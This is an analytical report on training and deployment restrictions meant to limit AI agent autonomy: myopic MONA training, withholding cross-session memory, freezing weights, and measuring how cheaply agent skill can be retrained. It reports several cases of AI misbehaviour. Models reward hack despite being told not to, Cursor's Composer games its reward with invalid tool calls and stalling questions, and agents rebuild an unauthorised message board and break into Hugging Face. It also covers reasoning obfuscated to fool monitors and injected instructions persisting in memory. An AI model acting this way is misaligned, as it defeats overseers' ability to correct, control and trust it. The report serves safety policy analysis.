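A developer who wants a weak agent needs to know whether MONA makes a model worse at long tasks. MONA is meant to stop training from rewarding plans that overseers cannot follow. Farquhar and colleagues say that agents trained myopically can still act over long periods, just as a model trained only to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs. The model has already learned from its training text how people carry out projects, and the overseers' approval rewards it for steps that advance one.

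Their theory supports this. If the approval equals the true value of continuing the task optimally, one-step training yields an agent that is optimal over the whole task, however long it is. If the approval reflects the prospects of an expert who takes over after the step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation, and an agent that is optimal under a faulty reward may be very good at cheating. But the results show that myopic reward does not by itself limit how long a task an agent can complete.

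Approval could even make long tasks easier to learn. In ordinary RL, a model learns almost nothing from failed attempts, and nearly every attempt at a long chain of unreliable steps fails. An overseer can grade each step of every attempt. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, includes methods that already score individual steps to improve tool use and multi-turn work. One of them, ARBOR, adds scores for an agent's search process so that the agent can keep learning when every attempt earns the same final reward, which stalls GRPO. Unlike MONA, these methods can combine step scores with outcome rewards, so they show only that grading steps can build agent skill.

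MONA limits a model to what its overseer can understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. An experienced engineer, however, can judge every stage of moving a company's database. Most of the unattended work that customers want to buy can be judged this way, so MONA could teach it.

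In a comment on the blog post, one reader worried that such training would produce an agent that impresses its overseers but cannot get anything done. A reply gave the example of booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back, and then clicking the booking link. The agent would be slightly inefficient but would still book the table. This also rewards the model for recovering from an error, one of the habits that a developer trying to avoid a strong autonomous agent would not want to teach.

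No published experiment appears to have measured the time horizon of a model trained with MONA. On current evidence, the method does not suppress or reliably delay autonomous work. An agent trained with MONA should be less likely to scheme over many steps, which matters a great deal if the worry is an agent that deceives its developer. But MONA does not protect against an attacker who wants help with a plan that people understand.

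Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend training today's systems with MONA. They think the risks from current systems are limited, and that developers can probably still notice reward hacking and correct it before it does catastrophic harm. Events since early 2025 have weakened this argument. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a September review from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reports that models sometimes ignore instructions not to reward hack, even while mentioning those instructions in their written reasoning. The written reasoning at least made this visible, but correction only prevents harm if it comes in time, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the company halted their training.

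### Single-turn reward without approval

A developer who doesn't want a model to gain agent skills could keep the myopic reward and leave out the approval. On the grid, agents without approval hacked less than agents with very noisy approval, but they often failed the task unless they had a longer optimisation horizon. This developer would want the model to fail at long tasks.

In the server repair, only the last turn would then earn credit. The model would get no training in reading logs or testing a fix, though it would still get some practice finishing a job from the middle of a long record. Intermediate rewards would undermine this restriction. If the environment ran the project's tests after every edit and rewarded each improvement, the model would learn to repair software over many turns even with γ at zero.

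Long-horizon skill can also develop in less obvious ways. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model with myopic reward and releases the one that does best on whole projects, the developer is selecting for that skill. A later round of ordinary RL would train it more directly, and anyone with the weights can run one.

Plain myopic reward is therefore similar to a cap of one turn, which allows no second step that could earn credit. The cap takes less compute, because the developer doesn't have to run long episodes from which the model learns little, and it leaves less room for mistakes in assigning reward. Plain myopic reward in long episodes would at best delay autonomy, and there seems to be little reason to choose it over the cap.

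### The chain of thought as one step

How myopic reward affects reasoning depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a chain of thought and its answer form a single step, however long they are. With only one reward, the ordinary and myopic objectives are the same. The reward for a right answer reinforces all the reasoning before it, including early plans that only become useful at the end. Overseer approval is unnecessary because there are no later steps to judge. Myopic reward therefore doesn't harm this kind of reasoning, with or without approval.

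Tools change this because each tool reply starts a new step. If a model calls a Python interpreter five times while solving a problem, its work has six steps. Under plain myopic reward, the first five get no reward for a correct answer, so the model never learns which calculations were worth making. Rewarding steps for an overseer's approval would restore some of that signal, but the overseer might mark down an unusual calculation that turns out to be essential. The developer could avoid both problems by keeping tools out of reasoning training, but this would reduce accuracy.

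Treating the whole chain as one step also weakens MONA's protection. Training then optimises over the full length of the chain, so a model can learn to use it to plan an elaborate deception of the grader. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough that it can be evaluated accurately and can't have dangerous effects on its own. They told the model in their programming prompts to give no reasoning and limited each response to 4,096 tokens, so their results don't show how MONA works with a model that thinks at length. A long chain is fairly safe when it ends in a proof for a proof checker, because the model does nothing in the world while it thinks and the checker is hard to fool. The danger is greater when the answer is a plan that a person must judge.

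If the chain were cut into shorter steps without an approval reward, only the last step would earn credit for the answer, and the thinking that produced it would go untrained. Another reader of the blog post suggested a version with approval, in which AI debaters argue over two possible next steps and a human rater picks one. The rater would prefer a longer route of clear steps to a correct leap that nobody could follow. This would make the reasoning easier to check, but it would penalise leaps that ordinary RL on checkable answers can discover.

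Grading the reasoning itself may also make it less trustworthy. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents that game their tool-use rewards, notes that scoring intermediate reasoning gives a model denser feedback but also a chance to obfuscate its reasoning or game the monitor. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites researchers who therefore recommend limiting the optimisation pressure on written reasoning, even at some loss of performance, so that people can keep using it to see what a model is doing.

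## Withholding memory between sessions

A model that can only work in short episodes might still complete a long project by spreading it over many sessions. For example, an agent limited to 20 turns could move three of a company's database tables, save a note listing them, and use the note to continue in the next session. A developer can try to prevent this by withholding persistent memory, which is information a system stores in one session and can read in a later one.

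Chen and colleagues define a session as a continuous period of interaction bounded by the interface, not the task. Whoever runs the scaffold can therefore keep a session open for weeks, so withholding memory between sessions works only if the developer also limits session length.

### Where assistants keep their memories

Most persistent memory is text stored outside the model. The scaffold adds some of it to the prompt in a later session, without changing the weights. The text may be a list of facts about the user, a searchable store of past material, files the model writes for itself, or notes that several agents share.

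ChatGPT has separate settings for saved memories and past chats. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* explains that saved memories are details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or dietary preferences. The other setting lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, though not on every detail. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out useful information from a user's chats. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026.

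Files suit coding agents, which can already create and read them. Anthropic's documentation has a page on how Claude remembers a project. Agents that share notes need a folder or message board they can all read and write. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions that the company deploys groups of agents that discuss a common task through a collaboration tool. Some researchers put memory into the weights instead. *RPMem* (2026), for example, turns each session into a small set of additional weights. Keeping the weights fixed after release rules this out.

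Switching off ChatGPT's memory means cutting off access to every place where it may hold remembered information. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* lists five: a memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in the user's Library, and connected apps. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. AI Toolbox's *How to manage ChatGPT memory*, which its publisher checked against OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, reports that a "temporary chat" can now use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message. OpenAI's original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, presented temporary chats as conversations without memory.

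### Not supplying memory and not training its use

A developer can withhold memory by storing nothing between sessions and giving the model no way to read earlier notes. This is a product decision that needs no change to training. Like any limit in the scaffold, it affects only people who use the developer's own product. Anyone else can save notes in a text file and paste them into the next prompt.

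A developer can avoid training a model to use memory by leaving out reinforcement learning environments in which the reward depends on what the model wrote down in an earlier session. The model then gets no practice in choosing what to save, finding it again or noticing that a note is out of date. This restriction applies wherever the weights are run, but it is only useful if the lack of practice makes the model worse at using memory.

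Withholding memory between sessions works worst when the model was trained with shared or stored notes. In July 2026, OpenAI cleared a message board that its agents had improvised, but the agents built another within days because clearing the board did not remove the habit of unauthorised communication they had developed during training.

### What training on memory adds

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used RL to teach small models to keep notes on long conversations. One part of the system adds, updates or deletes notes, and another answers questions from them. In one conversation, a man adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. The untrained model treated the second adoption as a contradiction and deleted Buddy from its notes, whereas the trained model merged the two facts.

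RL on the answering part, using only 152 questions and rewarding correct final answers, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 47.8 to 62.7, as judged by another model. The improvement carried over to two other collections of conversations without further training. Fine-tuning on examples written by GPT-5 reached a score of 58.8, so a developer who withheld this RL would still have to worry that a model could learn much of the same skill by imitation.

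In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a document in chunks and rewrite a short note after each one. On documents of 896,000 tokens, it answered 74% of questions, compared with 1.6% for the untrained model. The untrained model did not use the note-taking procedure, so the gap reflects both the procedure and the training. The notes serve a single task, and nothing passes to a later session.

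Later systems teach a model to judge whether a stored note applies. Agents in *MemHarness* (2026) can accept, adapt or reject each memory they retrieve. They learned to reject 56% of memories in a simulated shop but under 9% in a simulated household. The household agent's judgement was still crude, because its rejection rate rose only from 0.6% to 6.4% when the researchers changed a fact so that the memory no longer matched the situation.

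*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains, from training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on shopping, software repair, online research and machine learning tasks. The scaffold replaced the model's context partway through, and the model could save ordinary files to read afterwards. The shopping tasks are the closest to memory between sessions, since each has six linked sessions and the environment clears the transcript after every one. With the same access to files, the untrained model averaged 17.4% across the four kinds of task. Two ready-made memory systems raised its average only to 19.7% and 17.8%. After 12,800 training episodes, the model averaged 54.4%, and its shopping score rose from 11.6% to 97.1%.

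Two experiments by Luo and colleagues help show how much of the gain comes from memory and how much from practice at the tasks. When they emptied the trained model's saved files the first time its context was replaced, its average fell by 14.1 points. That is well under half of the 37-point gain, though the model could still write new notes afterwards. When they ran the same training without letting the model learn from its own note-writing, the average reached only 21.1%. Most likely, the model needed to learn note-taking before it could benefit from the rest of the training. These results give some support for withholding memory, at least in a very small model on tasks that overflow its context.

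The same study also shows why a developer would struggle to keep the raw ability out of a model. Before the study's training, the model assigned much higher probability to ordinary file commands than to special memory tools, presumably because it had learned file commands from code. A comparison model trained with six special memory tools tried to use them in only 53 of 261,941 responses. Withholding such tools would therefore achieve little, and removing file commands from the training text would damage the model's coding.

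### What an untrained model gains from a text file

*CoReMem* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests the restriction most directly. An agent works through a chain of problems in the same software project, with a new session for each problem. Its changes to the code carry over, but the record of how it made them does not. At the end of each session, before the next problem is known, the model writes a short memory, which is the only other thing passed to the next session. The table gives the share of problems solved on the 50 of the benchmark's 100 chains that Li and colleagues kept for testing.

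| Model | No memory | Memory file, no extra training | Memory file, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 14.0% | 15.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | 21.0% | 23.4% | 25.7% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 11.5% | 12.5% | 14.2% |

The file alone added between 1.0 and 2.4 points, mostly on problems that Li and colleagues classed as linked to the preceding one. It added between 2.5 and 3.4 points on those problems. On unlinked problems, it added 1.1 points for the 27-billion-parameter model and slightly lowered the scores of the other two.

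RL adds about two points more, mostly by making the model a better agent in general rather than by making memory more valuable. The training mixed sessions with the right memory, no memory and a memory from a different project. It rewarded success in fewer steps and gave extra credit to steps that used something from the memory. Afterwards, the 27-billion-parameter model solved about 2.3 points more with memory than without it, almost exactly what the memory file had added before the training. The extra credit did teach the model some caution. A memory from the wrong project added 2.1 steps per problem when the model was trained without the credit, but only 0.3 when it was trained with it.

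A customer can also get much of the trained model's performance from an untrained model by using more tokens. ReasoningBank, an existing method that distils general strategies from past work, raised the untrained 27-billion-parameter model to 25.2%, close to the trained model's 25.7%. It used more than twice as many tokens, mostly to write the memories. Adding memory does not always help, as Mem0, another existing system, slightly lowered Gemma's score.

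Li and colleagues tested three stronger models through their makers' APIs. Without any additional training, the file reduced the number of steps all three took. It also raised the share of problems solved for two of them and left it unchanged for Claude Opus. All the "untrained" models in these experiments had been through their makers' ordinary training, which probably included agent work. No published test starts with a strong reasoner whose developer deliberately left out both agent training and memory training.

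On this evidence, neither decision does much to limit autonomous software work. An agent without a memory file loses only a couple of points, because the project itself is a record of what earlier sessions did. Likewise, an agent moving the company's database can look at the new one to see which tables have arrived. Memory matters more when earlier decisions leave no trace in the workspace, as in the shopping tasks, where the agent must remember the customer's requirements. Even there, withholding the training only delays the skill, because a few thousand episodes were enough to teach it to a small model.

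### What reasoning loses

Withholding memory between sessions does not hinder a model on a hard problem it can solve in one session, because it needs nothing from earlier sessions. When a mathematician asks for a proof, for example, the model can still keep the notes it needs within the session, such as lemmas it has already proved.

Withholding memory between sessions makes a model less useful for research that builds on earlier work. Suppose a chemist spends Monday ruling out four explanations for a failed reaction and returns on Thursday with new measurements. A stateless model might propose the same four explanations again. The chemist can prevent this by pasting in Monday's conclusions, but has to know which of them matter. In *RMA*'s mathematics experiments, agents that kept full records between rounds of work scored more than three times as high as agents that kept nothing, so the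 loss can be large when nobody supplies the records.

How much a person would have to carry over depends on the kind of work. Li and colleagues removed one part of an agent's record at a time and reran the next problem. Removing the commands or the content read from the project made the next session longer, but removing the agent's written reasoning did not. A memory made mainly of file locations and commands for running or testing code saved as many steps as the full record in 6% of the space. A programmer could write such a note in a minute. The chemist's note would be harder to write because it would have to include the reasons for rejecting an explanation.

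### Reasons to keep a model stateless anyway

Testing is easier when every session starts from the same state. A developer can run the same prompt a thousand times and measure how often the model misbehaves, and the result applies to the model that customers will use. Once each user's assistant keeps its own notes, the developer can test only a sample of those sets of notes, and the ones that cause misbehavior may not exist until months after release.

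Without memory between sessions, errors also stop when the session ends. When the untrained model in *Memory-R1* deleted its record of Buddy, every later answer about the man's pets would have been wrong. A false belief about a project, or an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page, can also persist in the notes and influence later sessions whose users never saw where it came from. Li and colleagues point out that people can at least audit and delete plain-text memory. They also recommend removing passwords and other secrets before storage, which a system without memory doesn't need to do.

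The main objection is that users dislike explaining their diet, job or codebase every time they open a chat. OpenAI would not have kept rebuilding ChatGPT's memory if customers did not care about it. If a developer offers no memory, some users will switch to a competitor or add a memory file themselves.

The developer could compromise by storing preferences but not the state of projects. A user's dietary preference does little to help an agent resume a database migration. But a free-text store can hold either kind of note, and a size limit would not separate them, since a few file locations and commands are enough to resume a software project. A better control would be to let the model propose notes but require the user to read and approve them before the next session. A person would then see everything passed between sessions, and the chemist would still have Monday's conclusions on Thursday.

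## Keeping the weights fixed after release

If training continues after release, a model can learn from one session to the next even when the developer stores no notes between sessions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an agent as learning continually if it uses the record of its work and the feedback on it to update its scaffold's stored notes, the model's weights, or both. With updates to the weights, the chemist's model could retain on Thursday which explanations it had ruled out on Monday, without stored notes.

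Almost every developer already keeps the weights fixed. Most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights while they answer (S&P Global, 2026), and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says the same is true of frontier models.

### Why training in service is hard

All of a model's skills share the same weights, so an update that teaches it something new also changes weights that its old skills depend on. Researchers call severe loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training limits the problem by mixing all kinds of text and tasks, but a model updated while in service learns only from what its users have recently given it.

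The feedback is also poor, because few users say whether an answer was right. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of one company's code-completion training. The software records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so it can count a good suggestion as rejected when the programmer has only stopped to answer the phone.

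Finally, one set of weights usually serves every customer. If those weights kept changing with use, a habit that suits one company would spread to all the others, and an attacker could pose as a user to teach the model something harmful. Separate weights for each customer would prevent this, but the developer would have to test and store thousands of models. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that routine weight updates will come later than better memory, because teams first need answers about privacy, forgetting, poisoning and how to undo a bad update.

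### Retraining every few hours

The best-documented attempt comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

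0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to stay silent when p is below 25%.

This kind of RL needs feedback on the current version of the model, so Cursor repeatedly released a version, collected reactions to it and trained the next version on them, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

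In 2026, Cursor applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

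Composer also learned to cheat during training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

Composer comes closest to an agent that learns on the job by updating its weights, but each version stays fixed until the next replaces it. No developer appears to have announced training a flagship frontier model this way.

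### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL. A model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. The researchers fine-tune a copy on those statements, then ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the copy does well, they train the original to write more statements of that kind. The table gives the share of questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly after learning from one passage or from 200 together.

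| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after RL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage taught the model almost nothing, so learning a fact takes more than one exposure to it. The base model could understand these passages when they were in its prompt, so it is still easier to paste in the text.

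When Zweiger and colleagues fed the model one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell but did not collapse. Testing each set of statements also took 30 to 45 seconds because it required fine-tuning a model. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each update for forgetting, then accepts it, rejects it or scales it down.

In a preprint from November 2026, a 27-billion-parameter model changed some of its own weights without training tools. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that such gains accumulate. The researchers want a person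 to approve every model made this way.

### Learning while answering

Test-time training changes the weights while the model reads a prompt. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a 3-billion-parameter model attend to only the last 8,000 tokens of a 128,000-token text. After every thousand tokens, the model measures how well it predicted each next token and takes one training step:

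new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the thousand tokens),

where η sets the size of the step. By the end, it has made 128 small updates, and its weights hold a compressed version of the text. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change. Beside each of them, a second layer stays frozen to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

The method works only if pretraining prepares the model for it. During pretraining, Tandon and colleagues apply the updates to each training text and adjust the starting weights so that the model predicts well afterwards. In a small demonstration, the updates barely helped an unprepared model, while a prepared one did almost as well as a model that could attend to everything. The full version used longer texts about as well as a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens.

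*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out that knowledge gained this way disappears when the context does. Test-time training therefore serves as a substitute for a long context window, and an agent does not retain what it learned for later sessions unless the scaffold saves the altered weights.

Their own design, Hope, is meant to retain knowledge. It replaces each of a transformer's knowledge-storing layers with a chain of layers that update on different schedules, some after a few tokens and others rarely. If a fast layer loses something, a slower one may still hold it. They converted two Llama 3 models with 15 billion tokens of further pretraining, about half as many as Mellum 2's developers used to extend its context window. The converted models beat several other methods, including putting examples in the prompt, at learning new categories without forgetting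 old ones. But the tests involved sorting short texts, such as bank customers' questions, which is much simpler than running a project.

### Whether weeks of autonomy require it

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known case that fixed weights limit a model's usefulness. He argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, while a model stays at the level it had on release. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing better instructions for the next. Nobody would learn that way, he argues, yet users can teach a model only through written instructions. He doubts that having models summarise their earlier work will fix this, because Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together once its summary no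 longer included the reason for it.

Patel's own forecasts narrow the claim, though. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, which takes a competent manager a week. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as well as a person. So he expects AI to handle week-long projects four years before it can learn like a human. His argument is strongest for work like that of a video editor who has spent six months learning a client's taste.

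In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that something else limited agents on most useful tasks, since the agents of the time were often just confused. He also thought that people learn on the job by noticing what went well and adjusting, which RL could imitate. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but he thought both gaps were closing. Another commenter, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expected developers to begin by fine-tuning models on real work every week, then every day.

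Another reply is that notes already provide much of the learning that weight updates would. *When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that a memory file and the summary an agent writes when its context fills up are both messages to a later copy of the model, and that developers already train models to write good ones. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives this some support. It tested an agent with fixed weights that stored verdicts on its work and later corrections in an external memory. Using Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as an agent with a fixed document store, and the memory led to solutions for 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), however, holds that current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments, because growing stores return irrelevant notes and old lessons mislead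 the agent when the work changes.

METR's measurements count against the strong form of Patel's view. The 50% time horizon rose from under four hours for GPT-5 to about 16 hours, the limit of METR's tasks, by May 2026, and these models did not change their weights as they worked. Better training before release, longer contexts and better scaffolds were enough to produce this increase. But 16 hours is two working days, and METR compares models with people new to a project, which leaves out most of what an employee learns in six months. Naam estimated much shorter horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google, which fits Patel's account but also other explanations.

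No study has yet compared the same agent over several weeks of connected work with its weights fixed and with regular weight updates. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) comes closest, using a common test to compare agents that learn through context, weights or both. Its results suggest that RL on checkable tasks can improve how an agent uses its stored experience, so combining learning through context and weights may work best.

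### Testing the model that people use

Keeping the weights fixed helps safety evaluations stay valid, a benefit that doesn't depend on who is right about autonomy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that when a government institute tests a fixed model for dangerous capabilities, the result stays valid until the next update. An agent updated every five hours would go through 34 to 67 versions during the one to two weeks that a METR evaluation takes. Cursor's automated tests can catch a drop in coding skill between versions, but they would not show whether the agent had become better at long unsupervised projects.

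That matters for a developer who has withheld agent training, because the model could get that training from use after release. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before the user judges the result. Training on those judgements is RL with long episodes and a single reward at the end, the kind of training that a cap on episode length rules out. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel notes that developers now pay for environments that teach models to use a browser or Excel, and that this would be pointless if models could learn on the job. By the same reasoning, leaving those environments out would not stop such models from learning the same skills.

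### How frequent releases weaken the rule

Composer's weights are fixed between releases, so a developer could copy Cursor's five-hour release cycle and still claim to follow the rule. Slower releases reduce this problem but don't remove it. A monthly version trained on a month of customers' long sessions would acquire the same skills as a model that learned daily, but a few weeks later.

The rule therefore needs to cover what goes into each update and what happens before release. The developer could exclude customers' agent sessions from the training data, repeat the full autonomy tests on every version, and count any add-on weights made for one customer as a new version. Testing would also limit how often the developer could release updates. If each evaluation took two weeks, for example, daily updates would be impossible.

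### Costs now and later

Keeping the weights fixed after release takes almost nothing away from a model's reasoning today, but its knowledge of the news becomes outdated. Researchers at Georgia Tech have tested a remedy called Synapse, which fine-tunes a model on articles and questions that another model wrote about new events. Inc. Russia reports that Synapse raised one open model's accuracy on invented events to 79%, compared with 54% for another method. Searching a database still worked better for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and search doesn't change the weights.

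Updating a model's weights while it answers may help more with unfamiliar puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model on eight visual puzzles, which they chose because this kind of training could solve them. The model solved none when given examples in the prompt, but 72.5% of its attempts succeeded once it had learned to choose its own training settings. A developer could allow such updates and discard them after each answer, so that every session would start from the weights the developer had tested.

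If lasting updates come to work well, keeping the weights fixed could become a large disadvantage. A fixed model would never become more expert in a mathematician's field however long she worked with it, while a competitor's would. Patel thinks that copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learned, and that such a system might quickly become superintelligent in effect. That possibility is the strongest reason to keep the weights fixed, but it would also put developers under heavy commercial pressure to update them. There may be some warning, since Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that laboratories would release early versions of this kind of learning in 2026 and that human-level learning would take another five to ten years.

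On this evidence, keeping the weights fixed does not suppress autonomy, since models' time horizons grew in 2026 while their weights were fixed. It may delay work that depends on months of experience, but nobody has measured by how much, and anyone who can download a model can start training it again. The reasons to keep the weights fixed are that test results describe the model in use only while it stays the same, and that training on customers' long sessions would gradually undo the other restrictions.

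## Testing how cheaply agent skill can be trained back in

Whether a restriction suppresses autonomy or only delays it depends on how much data and computing it takes to train the withheld skill back in. Developers should therefore measure this for every restricted model before release. To do so, they fine-tune copies of the model on increasing amounts of agent data, test how well each copy works on its own, and plot the results against the amount of data.

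### Running the test

Let A(D) be the 50% time horizon of a copy fine-tuned on D tokens of agent trajectories, and let A_c be the horizon of the control. If half the control's horizon counts as recovery, the data part of the recovery cost is the smallest D for which

A(D) ≥ ½ · A_c.

Nobody knows beforehand whether restoring agent skill will take a million tokens of training or a billion, so the amounts tested should grow by a roughly constant factor, such as doubling. The test should also include the model as released and a copy that has taken a single training step, since these require almost no extra training. A large improvement after one step suggests that the model already had the skill and was only unfamiliar with the format.

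The developer shuffles one pool of trajectories and takes nested subsets from it, so that the set of 200 contains the set of 100. An unusually good trajectory in one set is then also in every larger set, and the difference between neighbouring points on the curve comes from the added data. A single shuffle can still give an unrepresentative sample when the sets are small, so the smallest sets need several shuffles.

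Every copy has to run in the same scaffold, with the same limits on turns and tokens. In their study of truncated transcripts, Dang and colleagues used a plain scaffold with a single terminal, so that differences in score would reflect the model more than the software around it. They also ran the whole evaluation, with its eight attempts per task, four times. The total number of successes typically varied by two or three between runs, so a smaller difference between two points on a curve would mean little.

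Repeated attempts also separate tasks a model solves reliably from those it solves by luck, which a single attempt per task cannot do. Dang and colleagues call a task fragile if the model solves it only once or twice in eight attempts. For the model trained on the shortest records, 15 of the 24 tasks it solved at least once were fragile, compared with 9 of 26 for the model trained on the longest records.

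Testers should also run the reasoning tests on each copy. Fine-tuning on agent records can weaken other abilities, and a copy that regained its autonomy but could no longer do mathematics would be poor evidence of what a competent attacker could build.

### Kimi-Dev

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published experiment to this test, although Moonshot ran it to build a better agent. The Kimi-Dev model began as a reasoner inside a fixed pipeline. The software prompts the model to identify which files need changing, then to write the change, and the model responds to each prompt in a single turn.

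Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Base, a model trained only to predict text, and mid-trained it on about 150 billion tokens of software changes. They then fine-tuned it on long chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 had written while locating faults, repairing them and writing tests. In the RL stage, a repair earned a reward of 1 if it passed the project's tests and 0 otherwise. A test earned 1 if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one. The model never got to retry after seeing a test result.

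Yang and colleagues then used 5,016 published trajectories from *SWE-smith* to train the model as an agent. The trajectories record Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software in synthetic environments. They fine-tuned four versions of the model: the raw one, and one from the end of each stage of training. They used the full set, nested subsets of 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 trajectories, and the two points that needed almost no training.

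The raw model got its best score on SWE-bench Verified after training on all 5,016 trajectories, about 400 million tokens. The fully trained reasoner matched that score with 100 trajectories, about 8.4 million tokens, or a 48th as many. This factor is rough because the subsets were far apart in size and the reasoner's score came from one attempt per problem. If the raw model's score was already levelling off as the training data grew, a slightly lower target would also make the factor considerably smaller.

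After training on the full set, the reasoner solved 48.6% of the problems in one attempt, about as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Yang and colleagues varied the turn limit, the raw model's results levelled off at around 50 turns, while the reasoner's kept improving beyond 70. They suggest that the habit of checking and revising within a long chain of thought carries over to long exchanges with an environment.

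A bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, illustrates this habit. Objects of a certain type had gained an attribute they should not have, because of a fault in a distant parent class. In the single-turn pipeline, Kimi-Dev named the wrong file in all 40 attempts. As agents, all four versions reproduced the bug, but their first repairs failed. Only the fully trained version then wrote a script to inspect every parent class and found the faulty one.

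Across many problems, though, better first attempts mattered more than better recovery. Yang and colleagues counted how many runs would have succeeded if the agent had submitted its first repair without testing it. Over three passes through the 500 problems, 484 of the raw model's runs and 605 of the reasoner's would have succeeded. Testing and revising added 94 successes for the raw model and 113 for the reasoner. So about 120 of the reasoner's 140 extra successes came from getting the repair right the first time, as one would expect if reasoning helps an agent mainly by making each step more reliable.

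### What Kimi-Dev had already seen

Kimi-Dev is an imperfect stand-in for a reasoner without agent training, because its mid-training text already contained agent patterns. About 10 billion tokens were simulated sessions in which a model opened files, searched for keywords and edited code, but could not run anything. Yang and colleagues inserted passages in which the agent opens the wrong file, realises this and moves on. They included the sessions four times, so these made up 40 billion of the 150 billion mid-training tokens. Another 20 billion tokens had a similar structure, pairing programmers' explanations with their successive code changes.

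The mid-trained version, which had neither the long chains of thought nor the RL, was about level with the finished reasoner once both had trained on 200 trajectories. Much of the reason the reasoner needs less agent data therefore seems to be mid-training, which taught it software knowledge, agent patterns or both. A developer who had filtered out the simulated sessions might need more than 100 trajectories to restore agent skill, but no experiment has compared mid-training with and without those sessions.

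The benchmark is also a weak test of autonomy. In the single-turn pipeline, with one repair and one test, Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of the same problems, so turning it into an agent barely raised its single-attempt score. The agent did better over repeated attempts, solving 74.0% of the problems at least once in ten tries, while the pipeline needed 30 tries to reach 73.8%. A recovery test needs tasks that can't be finished in one answer, or the curve will mostly measure how well the model repairs software.

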